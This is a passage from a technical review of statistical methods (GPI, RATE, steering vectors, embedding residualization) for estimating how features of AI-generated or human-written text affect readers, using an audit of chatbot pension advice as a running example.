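The full method had less bias in seven of the eight settings. Its 95% intervals were much better than those from predictions alone, but they still missed the true effect far more than 5% of the time. Gui and Veitch attribute this to inaccurate predictions. In the simulated datasets where the predictions were closest to the truth, the intervals contained the true effect almost 95% of the time. Researchers with real data can't identify those cases because they don't know the true values of Q₀ and Q₁.

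Coverage also depended heavily on the choice of propensity model. Estimating the score from each text's nearest neighbours, a standard flexible method, cut coverage to between 0% and 39%. Plain logistic regression did as well as the more complex model used for the main results. All these methods used the same two predictions, so a researcher could get a very different interval by changing only the propensity model.

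Gui and Veitch also applied the method to real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the chance of a timely response by 20 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 23). They note that the positive effect matches intuition, but the data provide no independent way to check it. The adjustment also can't remove differences between customers that their complaints don't describe.

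### Using a language model's internal representation

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026, Journal of the American Statistical Association) uses the data to determine a larger summary of the text. Its method, GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI), starts from the numbers inside a language model as it writes a text. A companion paper, *Leveraging generative AI for causal inference with unstructured data* (2026, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences), extends the method to images and to texts that act as confounders.

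The procedure for a text feature is:

1. Have an open-weight model, one whose internal workings anyone can download and inspect, write the texts. If the texts already exist, instruct the model to repeat them word for word.
2. Save the model's internal representation of each text, R.
3. Code whether each text has the feature, show each person a randomly chosen text, and record the outcome.
4. Train a neural network that compresses R into a shorter summary, f(R), and predicts the outcome from it. One branch of the network, μ₁, makes predictions for texts with the feature, and another, μ₀, for texts without it. Training minimizes the squared prediction error, Σᵢ (Yᵢ − μ_Zᵢ(f(Rᵢ)))².
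5. Freeze the summary and estimate the propensity score from it, π(f(R)).
6. Combine the parts, using cross-fitting.

Writing fᵢ for f(Rᵢ), the estimator is:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ μ₁(fᵢ) − μ₀(fᵢ) + Zᵢ(Yᵢ − μ₁(fᵢ))/π(fᵢ) − (1 − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ₀(fᵢ))/(1 − π(fᵢ)) ]

The first two terms are the predicted effect for each text, and the other two use observed outcomes to correct the predictions. This estimates the ATE over all the texts, not just those with the feature.

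Imai and Nakamura call the summary a deconfounder. Many different summaries would work, as long as they predict the average outcome as well as the full representation R does once the feature is known, and don't determine the feature. R itself fails the second condition because it determines the text, which determines the feature. Adjusting for R is therefore no better than adjusting for every word.

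For the same reason, Imai and Nakamura object to learning the summary and the propensity score together. DragonNet, a popular network design, trains one summary to predict both the outcome and the feature. Since R contains enough information to predict the feature perfectly, successful training produces a summary that also predicts it perfectly, and the propensity scores go to 0 or 1. In GPI, each branch is trained only on texts from its own group, so recording which group a text belongs to doesn't improve the network's predictions.

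Gui and Veitch also use DragonNet, but the objection applies less directly to them because they use its prediction of the feature only in training and estimate the propensity score from two numbers. Training on that prediction is meant to stop the network from discarding confounders that predict the feature strongly but the outcome weakly. A summary of the text has to keep enough information to remove confounding without keeping so much that it destroys overlap.

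### The separability assumption

GPI works only if the feature and the confounding properties are separable. This means that the feature can be changed without changing anything else that influences readers, and that the confounding properties do not determine the feature.

*Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives two toy examples. In the first, the feature is a male pronoun and the confounder is a mention of a lawyer or doctor. Male pronouns are more common in the sentences about lawyers and doctors, but an editor can change "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession, so separability holds. In the second, the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun. Changing the title in "Mr. Zhou said he would pay" requires changing the pronoun too, so separability fails.

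Separability therefore allows even a strong correlation between two properties, as long as a text can have one without the other. A confident pension answer can include a warning about exit fees, even if the chatbot seldom writes one. A confident answer that doesn't sound expert is much harder to imagine, so it may be impossible to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of sounding expert.

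Properties that come in degrees are a problem too. Suppose researchers code an answer as confident if it scores above 5 on a 10-point scale, but savers respond to every step on the scale. The exact score then influences savers, so it is one of the confounding properties. But it also determines whether the answer counts as confident, which breaks the assumption. Confidence, warmth and flattery all come in degrees, so experiments on chatbots could easily have this problem.

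Readers may also disagree about whether an answer is confident. In an appendix to the earlier version, Imai and Nakamura use the coded feature as an instrument for what each reader perceives, dividing the feature's effect on the outcome by its effect on perception. Suppose hedging lowers the share of savers who move their money by 8 percentage points and raises the share who perceive hedging from 20% to 70%. Among savers whose perception changes, hedging then lowers the share who move their money by 8/0.5 = 16 percentage points. The calculation assumes that hedging never makes someone less likely to perceive hedging, and that it influences only people who notice it. The second assumption is doubtful for tone, which may influence people who don't notice it. Researchers should ask about perceptions after they record the outcome, because the question draws attention to the tone.

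### Four thousand generated biographies

To test GPI on data where they knew the true effect, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, write 4,000 biographies of fictional politicians. The feature was whether a biography contained the word "military", "veteran" or "army". The confounders were a topic that combined politics with education, and how positive the language was. They simulated readers' responses with a formula in which the average effect of the feature was between 10 and 20, and did not give the confounders to any method.

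In another scenario, they deliberately violated separability by defining the feature and one confounder as topics that share many words, such as "college", "senator" and "elected". The table uses the detailed results from the earlier version. Each cell gives the average bias, followed by the share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect.

| Scenario | Confounding | No adjustment | Two predictions | GPI |
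|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Weak | 3.6 (0%) | 0.6 (93%) | −0.3 (94%) |
| Separable | Moderate | 8.0 (0%) | 2.1 (92%) | −1.1 (95%) |
| Separable | Strong | 86.0 (0%) | 208 (26%) | −14.6 (88%) |
| Not separable | Weak | 2.2 (3%) | 6.2 (5%) | 3.2 (0%) |
| Not separable | Moderate | 4.4 (0%) | 12.1 (6%) | 6.7 (0%) |
| Not separable | Strong | 44.0 (0%) | 207 (26%) | 76.3 (0%) |

When separability held, GPI had the least bias and its intervals were mostly reliable. Under strong confounding, though, the bias was about as large as the effect of interest. The intervals usually contained the true effect only because they were 113 points wide on average, so a researcher would have learned almost nothing from them. Even the "weak" confounding was severe, since one confounder shifted the outcome by 50 points and the effect of interest was at most 20.

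When separability failed, every method did badly, and a simple difference in means, with no adjustment, had the least bias. GPI's bias was about 50% larger under weak and moderate confounding, and over 70% larger under strong confounding. Researchers who aren't sure that their feature is separable therefore can't assume that the adjusted estimate is the cautious choice.

The simulation used 4,000 texts and 200 repetitions, but all the repetitions used the same biographies and differed only in random noise, so they don't show how the results would vary with a new set of texts. Imai and Nakamura also tuned their own network's design on the weak-confounding scenario and left most of the rival methods' settings at their defaults. In a separate test with moderate confounding, GPI's intervals remained close to 95% coverage with as few as 1,000 texts.

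### Estimates from real readers

Imai and Nakamura then reanalysed Fong and Grimmer's ratings of real candidates' biographies. They had Llama 3 repeat each biography and coded military background with the same three keywords. In a May 2026 talk, *GenAI-Powered Inference*, Imai presented results for the same ratings with "war" added to the keywords.

| Method | Three keywords | With "war" added |
|---|---|---|
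| Predictions alone, using BERT | −4.3 (−4.3 to −4.2) | −2.6 (−2.6 to −2.5) |
| Two predictions and propensity scores, using BERT | 45.7 (33.7 to 57.7) | −67.8 (−110.0 to −25.6) |
| GPI | 4.9 (1.9 to 8.6) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.1) |

BERT is an older and smaller language model. With one more keyword, the estimate from the method based on two predictions fell by 113 points on a 100-point scale. Other settings may also have differed between the two analyses, but that could not make both estimates believable. GPI's estimate barely changed and is close to the 3 to 4 points that Fong and Grimmer found for their two military features.

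The comparison is probably a harder test of Gui and Veitch's method than most applications would be. Only 7% of the ratings were of biographies with one of the three keywords. Imai and Nakamura also used the method to estimate an average effect over all biographies, but Gui and Veitch recommend it for estimating the effect among texts that have the feature. All 5,291 propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99, which was a clear warning sign.

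GPI's intervals may also be too narrow. The published procedure treats individual ratings as independent and splits them at random, instead of keeping all the ratings of one text together.

Nobody knows the true effect of a military background, so a plausible estimate is only weak evidence that the adjustment worked. The Hong Kong experiment offers a better benchmark, because Fong and Grimmer randomly combined the arguments in each text. Imai and Nakamura compared GPI with the original estimates for the argument about American commitments. In the first run, GPI gave 6.2 points and the original analysis 5.2, while the two methods based on BERT gave 24.4 and 26.6. In the second run, GPI gave 2.0 points, with an interval that included zero, and the original analysis 2.7. The BERT-based method with propensity scores gave 2.8, closer to the original than GPI. Since the design had already removed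 most of the confounding, these results show that GPI did little damage where little adjustment was needed, but not that it can remove strong confounding.

*GenAI-Powered Inference* (Imai and Nakamura, 2025), a preprint of the companion paper, used GPI to reanalyse a persuasion experiment by Blumenau and Lauderdale in which 3,317 people compared pairs of political arguments. The 336 arguments covered 12 issues and used 14 kinds of rhetoric. Appeals to authority were the most persuasive, and attacks on a person's character made an argument less persuasive. The results were similar whether the representations came from a model with one billion, eight billion or 70 billion parameters.

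This agreement suggests that the choice of model made little difference. It is not evidence of separability, because a confounder that can't be separated from a kind of rhetoric would bias all three analyses in the same way. The new estimates were much more precise than the originals. Part of this gain in precision may come from replacing the original model's random effect for each argument, which allowed for unmeasured differences between arguments. With only 24 arguments for each kind of rhetoric, such differences could still matter.

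In all three studies, people read texts written by humans. The biographies that Llama 3 wrote itself had only simulated readers.

### Could an auditor use it on a deployed chatbot?

GPI's requirements seem to rule out most commercial chatbots. The method requires access to the model's internal representation, which companies with closed models don't provide. The same representation must also always produce the same text, but chatbots usually generate text partly at random. Imai and Nakamura also advise against using models with memory or processing texts in batches, because either could create hidden links between observations.

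An auditor can avoid much of this by having an open model repeat the closed model's answers. As Imai and Nakamura point out, only the step from the representation to the text has to be deterministic. The chatbot can therefore generate the original answer randomly, provided that the open model repeats it exactly. An auditor of pension advice could collect 2,000 answers from a commercial chatbot, show each to a randomly chosen saver, and use Llama 3 only for the analysis. The auditor can easily check that each repeated answer matches the original. In the biography simulation, representations taken when the model repeated the texts gave somewhat more precise estimates than those taken when it first wrote them.

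With this workaround, the auditor learns nothing about the closed model's own representation and so can't identify which internal activations produced the feature. This matters little for estimating effects on readers, who see only the text.

A more serious weakness is that researchers normally keep only the open model's representation of the last token (a word or part of a word). Llama 3 produces 4,096 numbers for each token, so for a 400-token answer they keep 4,096 of about 1.6 million numbers. The full representation certainly contains everything needed to reproduce the text, but the numbers for the last token may not. Imai and Nakamura call keeping only the last token an approximation that generally works well. Their evidence comes mostly from short biographies and arguments, and a warning in the middle of a long chatbot answer might be easier to lose.

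Even a perfect representation of the text can't replace random assignment. In chat logs, GPI could adjust for an answer's other properties and still attribute the effects of the user's prior intentions to the answer's tone. An auditor should therefore randomly assign the collected answers to new people, which means studying single answers outside the conversations they came from. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) extends GPI to sequences of features.

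### Checking for problems

The simplest check is to plot the estimated propensity scores. In the simulation that violated separability, GPI's scores for biographies without the feature clustered near zero, which would have alerted a researcher to the problem. Imai and Nakamura suggest dropping texts with extreme scores, capping the scores, or giving more weight to texts where overlap is good. But if a researcher drops every answer with a score below 0.05, for example, the result no longer applies to the kinds of answers that the chatbot almost never hedges.

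They also compute an independence-of-support score, which measures how much the range of the summary differs between texts with and without the feature. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For the real biographies, the score was 0.10 with GPI and 0.41 with the BERT-based methods. In the Hong Kong data, GPI scored 0.04 in both runs. The BERT-based methods scored 0.28 in the first run, when their estimates were far too high, and 0.07 in the second, when their estimates were reasonable.

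Both checks can detect a summary that contains too much information about the feature, but not one that contains too little about the confounders. If the network failed completely and produced random numbers, those numbers would be unrelated to hedging and the propensity scores would all be moderate. The summary would pass both checks easily, even though the estimate would be no better than the raw difference in means.

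Researchers can check whether the summary misses confounders by coding one they know about, adding it to the analysis and seeing whether the estimate changes. If the summary captures that confounder, the estimate should stay about the same. Imai and Nakamura did this in a study of censorship on Weibo, where the text was a confounder and not the treatment. They added the share of each post's words that came from a list of 60 sensitive keywords. GPI's estimates changed by about 6% on average in the full sample, while estimates from an older method that matches similar texts changed by about 100%.

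That contrast overstates the difference between the methods. The matching method used only 879 posts, and GPI's estimates changed by 13% to 37% on the same posts. Most of the matching method's average change also came from one outcome, the number of later posts, where its estimate changed by 251%. For the share of posts that went missing, the matching method was more stable than one of the two versions of GPI.

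Researchers can test separability more directly by having a person or a language model change only the feature in each text, then collecting new responses and repeating the analysis. If the edits change the feature and nothing else, and separability holds, the new estimate should be close to the original. This test requires a second round of participants.

### How much could a missing property matter?

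No check can prove that the summary includes everything that influences readers. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, therefore calculate how far an estimate could be wrong if something is missing. Their limit on the bias depends on four numbers:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Researchers can estimate σ and ν from the data. σ², called fidelity, is the average squared error in predicting the outcome. ν² measures overlap and is the average squared weight the estimator gives to a text. Smaller values are better for both. C_Y and C_D are assumptions about the missing properties. C_Y reflects how much these properties would improve the prediction of the outcome, and C_D reflects how much they would change the weights.

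In the pension example, σ is about 0.49, ν is about 2.3, and the estimated effect of hedging on all answers is −8 points. If C_Y and C_D are both 0.2, the bias is at most 0.49 × 2.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 4.5 points, so the true effect is between −12.5 and −3.5. If both are 0.3, the limit is about 10 points, which is larger than the estimated effect, so the researcher can no longer be sure that hedging discourages savers from moving.

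A richer summary of the text usually predicts the outcome better, which lowers σ, but it also tends to reveal the feature, which raises ν. Suppose the propensity score for answers that state the yearly saving were 0.02 instead of 0.2. Then ν would be about 5.3, and even with C_Y and C_D at 0.2 the bias could exceed 10 points. To compare summaries, Lin and colleagues use a robustness value:

RV = |estimated effect| / (σ × ν)

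The estimate keeps its sign as long as C_Y × C_D is smaller than this value. In the original example it is about 0.07.

Lin and colleagues tested these measures on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes. The votes depended on ten categories of words, such as internet slang. They estimated each category's effect while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, the estimates came closer to the true effects, prediction improved and overlap got worse. The robustness value rose, so better prediction outweighed the loss of overlap in these data. They warn that this may not be true elsewhere.

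They also used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, and compared their estimates with a clinical trial. They took both the drug used and the weight lost from the posts, so this tests adjustment for text, not the influence of text on readers. For every text summary they used, the confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. A large embedding called MPNet had particularly poor overlap. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved overlap without much loss of fidelity, and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. An auditor could easily try the same compression before collecting more data.

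The robustness value does not measure sampling error. Lin and colleagues call their best estimate for the drugs robust but noisy, because plausible omissions would not reverse its sign but its confidence interval included zero. A reader who saw only the robustness value might wrongly conclude that the data showed which drug worked better.

It is also hard to know what values of C_Y and C_D are realistic. Lin and colleagues got a sense of scale by leaving out information they knew to be relevant. They removed four categories in turn (movement, science, exercise and healing) and measured how much each omission reduced explanatory power. They then masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. The reduction was much larger, but even an omission of that size would not have reversed the sign of the estimate.

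Researchers can make a similar comparison with pension answers. Leaving out the yearly saving changes the estimated effect of hedging from −8 to −10.7 points, a shift of 2.7. A missing property would have to shift the estimate three times as far to account for the whole effect. This is reassuring only if the yearly saving is one of the strongest influences on savers. If researchers have coded only minor properties, the comparison will make almost any estimate look robust.

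## Rewriting and steering text to change one feature

The methods in the previous section adjust for differences between texts that already exist. Researchers can also try to prevent those differences by having a language model write two versions of each text. For example, a model can change "You will save £200 a year by moving" to "You might save £200 a year by moving", and researchers can show each version to a random half of the savers. If only the hedging changes, the difference in mean outcomes is the feature effect.

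Tierney and colleagues used this design with human editors, but a model is much cheaper. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60. However, it is hard to get the model to leave everything else in the text unchanged. The human editors could copy and paste the original statement, which preserved even its typos, whereas GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to change.

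### What else changes in a rewrite

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve argumentative texts and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. The texts were two sets of student essays, one of which had three successive drafts of each essay, and very short arguments in English and German.

| Property | Change after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Length | 5% to 37% shorter on average, but 40% longer for the very short arguments |
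| Words | Longer on average |
| Sentences | Llama 3.1 merged sentences about six to eight times per text in the drafts |
| Tone | Less positive in English, more positive in German |
| Argument structure | About five to nine fewer sentences classed as premises in the drafts |

Some of the premises that appear to be missing are probably still there, because the classifier counts sentences and the models merged many of them. The classifier also labels only 77% of sentences correctly. But the models made other changes that were obvious. Llama 3.1 added headings to some essays and invented additional references when the writer had cited some.

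These models had a broad instruction to improve the text. A request to change one property would probably have fewer side effects, but it would still have some. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a text and nothing else, then had it change the sentiment back. Automatic quality scores for the texts didn't return to where they started, as they would have if the model had followed the instruction exactly.

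Comparing human originals with AI rewrites is therefore risky. If savers read confident answers written by a financial adviser and hedged versions written by a model, the hedged answers may also be shorter, more formal and better organized. In Huber and Niklaus's study, two reviewers who didn't know which texts were rewrites preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. Such a preference could hide a real effect of hedging or create a false one.

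Having a model write every version avoids this problem, but different instructions can still change more than one property. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations that were similar in length and reading level. But the prompt for the extreme version asked for propaganda and logical fallacies, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting exaggeration made this an impure test of persuasiveness. Changing the prompt also changed the prediction in 2 of 58 cases about income and 3 of 58 about students, and the researchers left those cases out of the experiment.

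### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers want to know which properties of an answer raise its score. The method rewrites each text once to change the feature and again to change it back, then compares the two rewrites. GPT-4o produces both rewrites and removes typos from both, so the typos don't affect the comparison.

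Let R be the score and y a text that has the feature. Re(y, 0) is a rewrite of y without the feature, and Re(y, 1) is a rewrite with it. The two possible comparisons are:

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text that starts without the feature, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order. RATE averages the double-rewrite differences over all texts.

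To test the method, the researchers chose a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

In the single-rewrite comparison, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points, but the typos cause the drop. The double-rewrite comparison gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of the original reviews both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos. RATE, which uses double rewrites, stayed close to zero.

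In a second test, the researchers used a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Length should have little effect on its classifications. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison then gave a large estimate for the effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

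For widely used reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison did. One of the models had been designed to correct another's preference for long answers, and the RATE estimates suggested that the improvement was smaller than it looked. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so these results show only that the choice of method matters. The evidence that RATE is accurate comes from the artificial tests.

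### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose GPT-4o deletes a worked example from a pension answer when it adds hedges, and doesn't restore the example when it removes the hedges. Both rewrites then lack the example, so its loss doesn't affect the estimate. But suppose the model tends to add a warning about exit fees when it hedges, and to delete the warning when it makes an answer confident. Rewriting the answer a second time doesn't remove this difference, so the estimated effect of hedging includes the effect of the warning.

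RATE removes the general traces of rewriting, but not the changes that occur when editing one property also alters another. The side effects that worry researchers most are often of this second kind, because models learn from text in which properties such as hedges and warnings tend to appear together.

The second assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the feature. If hedging lowers the score of a rough text more than that of a polished one, RATE measures its effect in polished texts. This limits a study of human writing more than an audit of chatbot answers, which are usually polished already.

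### Showing rewrites to people

None of the tests of RATE involved human readers. A reward model can score every version of a text, but a saver who has read the confident version will read the hedged one with the first in mind. Researchers would therefore have to randomly assign each saver to one version and compare the groups. This needs no more savers than a single-rewrite design, because nobody has to read the original.

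A simpler way to put both versions through the model is to paraphrase the original without changing the feature. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text as the edit. When they used this kind of baseline to reanalyse an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, fewer than the six or so expected by chance at the usual 5% level. The method did find gender bias when the task was to guess people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect real effects.

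The problem is partly different with people. Yang and colleagues counted changes in either direction, and almost any edit will change some answers. When savers' decisions are averaged, changes in opposite directions cancel, so a paraphrase matters only if it makes the answers more or less convincing overall. Suppose 50% of savers move their money after reading the original confident answers, 53% after an equally confident paraphrase, and 45% after a hedged rewrite. The effect of the rewrite is −5 points compared with the original and −8 points compared with the paraphrase. If the paraphrase and the rewrite have the same side effects, −8 points is the effect of hedging.

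A study with 1,000 savers in each group couldn't reliably detect the paraphrase's 3-point effect, because the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points. Researchers should therefore use the paraphrase as the comparison even if its results don't differ significantly from the original's. If they can include only two groups, they should leave out the original.

### Steering as a dose

Researchers can vary the strength of a property in small steps by steering a model's internal activations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering in two randomized trials with 3,534 UK adults. The researchers trained a steering vector, a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, that makes the model behave as if it wants a relationship with the user. Adding or subtracting the vector produced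 five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They preferred steering to prompting because participants can talk a model out of its instructions more easily than they can undo a change to its activations.

In a calibration study with 297 people before the trials, the behaviour became stronger in proportion to the dose, with little loss of coherence. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score 100 other models on the same behaviour, and found that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This makes it possible to relate the experiment to products people use.

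In the main trial, 2,028 participants were asked to talk to their assigned model every weekday for four weeks. They rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 5.4 to 9.5). The difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points (interval −1.9 to 2.3). Moderately warm versions were the most appealing, which a comparison of only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

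The strength of the steering can be set precisely, but the vector changes several features at once. It increases humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and personal disclosures, and we can't tell from the trial which of them people responded to. Other properties, such as accuracy, may also have changed. Coherent text can still be wrong, and in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained to be warmer made more factual errors. The similar helpfulness ratings are mildly reassuring about accuracy, although users don't always notice errors.

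### 607,500 steered texts

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, by Feldman and colleagues, combines steering with an attempt to adjust for its side effects. The researchers steer with single features from sparse autoencoders. If a is the model's activation at some point in the text and d is the direction of the feature, steering replaces a with:

a′ = a + α‖a‖d

Here ‖a‖ is the size of the activation and α sets the strength, so the push is proportional to the activation's size. The researchers took 300 texts from each of three collections: comments at council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit comments. Three models wrote responses to each text at 25 strengths. With nine features for each model and collection, this produced 607,500 responses.

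Not every feature responds well to steering. Some hardly change, and others do nothing until a certain strength and then jump. Feldman and colleagues therefore score each feature on intensity and coherence. They measure the intensity of a response by how closely the model's activations point in the direction of the feature, averaged over the text. A feature gets a high intensity score if this measure rises steeply and steadily with α:

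intensity score = |slope| × range / average distance from a straight line

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rates the coherence of each response from 0 to 3. The IC score is the product of the two scores. Features from the middle layers scored highest on average in all three models.

A high score means researchers can strengthen the feature without producing gibberish, but other properties of the text may still change. Gemini rates coherence under instructions to disregard tone, sentiment and aggressive language, so its ratings wouldn't reflect a change in any of them. The intensity score describes the model's activations, which may not match how readers perceive the feature.

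One of the paper's examples shows what the scores can miss. A resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the researchers steer the reply with a feature for insults.

| Strength, α | Measured intensity | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.016 | Thanks the resident and supports the ban |
| 0.2 | −0.010 | Polite, but raises objections and suggests alternatives |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | Insults the resident and dismisses the proposal |

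The model's replies stopped supporting the ban before they became insulting. If residents disliked the third reply more than the first, researchers couldn't tell whether the insults or the loss of support caused the difference. One example doesn't show how common this side effect is, but the adjustment has to handle side effects like it.

### Removing the feature from the embedding

Feldman and colleagues compare the fifth of responses with the highest intensity to the fifth with the lowest. They keep only source texts that produced responses in both groups, and weight the responses so that both groups draw equally on each source. This controls for differences in subject matter between sources. They also want to adjust for an embedding of each response to deal with the side effects of steering, but they run into the overlap problem. The raw embeddings predict almost perfectly which group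 a response belongs to, so the two groups have no comparable responses.

They solve this by cleaning the embeddings before adjusting for them, which they call residualization. The main version predicts each number in the embedding from the group alone and subtracts the prediction. With only two groups, the best prediction is the group's average. The second version deletes the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because it often contains much of the information about the feature. GenAI-Powered Inference instead uses readers' responses to decide which information to keep.

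The researchers tested both versions on simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. The table shows the average size of the bias.

| Features | Model | Raw embeddings | Group averages removed | First component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC score above 0.5 | Gemma 2 | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| IC score below 0.5 | Gemma 2 | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
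| | Llama 3.1 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 1.78 | 379.38 | 0.80 |

Cleaning removed most of the bias for features that responded well to steering. The 379 in the last row has a standard deviation of 1,279, so some of the estimates must have been very wrong. The researchers sensibly leave low-scoring features out of their main results, but the failure shows that the first version of cleaning can be much worse than no cleaning.

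They also prove a limit on the bias that remains after adjusting for an imperfect set of controls:

|bias| ≤ 2Lδ

L is the most that the expected outcome can change when the rest of the text changes by one unit. δ is the most that the rest of the text can differ, on average, between the two groups among responses with the same cleaned embedding. The bias is small if readers don't react strongly to the rest of the text, or if little difference in it remains between the groups. The proof in the appendix gives the tighter limit Lδ.

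Researchers can't calculate this limit from their data, because they have no separate measurement of "the rest of the text". The theorem gives the conditions under which cleaning would work, but researchers can't use it to check whether their cleaning has worked.

### A case where cleaning changes nothing

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that savers rate the idea of moving their pension, and that their rating depends on whether the answer is confident (T = 1) and on how many claims it makes about savings (x):

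Y = 2T + 3x

Confident answers also contain one more claim on average, so the number of claims is x = T + u, where T is 1 for confident answers and 0 for others, and u is variation unrelated to confidence. An example with four answers is enough to show the problem.

| Answer | Claims, x | Rating, Y | Claims minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Hedged | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
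| Confident | 2 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Confident | 3 | 11 | 0.5 |

The effect of confidence is 2 points, the difference between the two answers with two claims each (8 − 6). The raw difference in means is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, because the confident answers also make more claims. The last column shows x after subtracting each group's average. Comparing answers with the same adjusted value gives 8 − 3 = 5 and 11 − 6 = 5, the same as with no adjustment.

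Cleaning has removed the information that confident answers make more claims, the difference the analyst needed to adjust for. A check for overlap would not reveal the problem, because each cleaned value occurs in both groups.

The result is consistent with the theorem. Here L is 3, because each claim adds 3 points. Answers with the same cleaned value still differ by one claim, so δ is 1. The published limit is therefore 6, and the tighter one is 3, which equals the error.

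The problem does not depend on these particular numbers. In an ordinary linear regression, controls whose group averages are equal can never change the estimated difference between the groups. More flexible models can pick up differences that remain once the averages are equal, such as one group varying more than the other, but side effects of steering will often be differences in averages. Deleting the first principal component carries a similar risk. If insults and opposition to the ban increase together, the component that captures one will probably capture much of the other.

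The simulations couldn't have revealed this problem because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the cleaned embeddings, so their simulated readers didn't respond to anything that cleaning had removed. Real readers respond to the whole text, but the study had no human participants. The results tables also omit the plain difference in means, which should do well in a simulation with so little confounding.

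Cleaning the embeddings is still useful when steering has few side effects. The plain difference in means is then roughly right, and adjusting for the cleaned embeddings can make the estimate more precise or show how the effect varies between kinds of text. But cleaning can't be relied on to correct the estimate when steering changed something else that matters to readers.

This objection follows arithmetically from the paper's own setup, and no published reply seems to raise or answer it. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) mention the paper only in passing in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, as an example of steering that nobody can inspect directly. They instead start each step of a model's reasoning with chosen words, such as "For example", so that anyone can read the intervention. It could still have side effects, and they describe their own results as associations.

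A better test would use real readers and a known effect. Tierney and colleagues have suitable data, because their human-edited pairs provide an estimate of the true effect. They selected texts so that humility and respectfulness were correlated, and adjusted the outcomes so that respectfulness affected them. Weighting texts by simple word counts recovered the effect of humility. Gui and Veitch's method gave estimates close to the unadjusted difference, even after the researchers capped its extreme propensity scores. Testing the cleaned embeddings on the same data would show whether they do better.

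### Checks before anyone reads the texts

Analysis can't reliably repair a bad pair of texts, so researchers should look for problems before they recruit participants. They should first check whether readers perceive a change in the feature. When Tierney and colleagues dropped the edits that failed this check, 4.74% of the original statements were left without a usable edit, so they dropped those too. Dropping failed edits makes the comparison cleaner, but the result then applies only to texts that can be edited successfully.

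The next step is to check that every figure, warning and recommendation in one version of the pension answer is also in the other. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) automates part of this work. A language model scores the original and rewritten transcripts of earnings calls on properties such as confidence and sentiment, and flags invented figures or false statements. This model is another copy of the one that did the rewriting, Llama 3 70B, so it may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. It would be better to use a different model and have people check a sample of its decisions.

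Researchers can also code other properties that might matter, such as tone and the number of claims, and compare their averages between the versions. Small differences may do little harm. In the earlier exit-fee example, a gap of 10 percentage points in how often the warning appears would cause an error of only 1 point. Testing whether the other coded properties predict which version is which is more informative than testing whether a program can tell the versions apart from their raw embeddings, because the program would detect the hedging even if nothing else differed.

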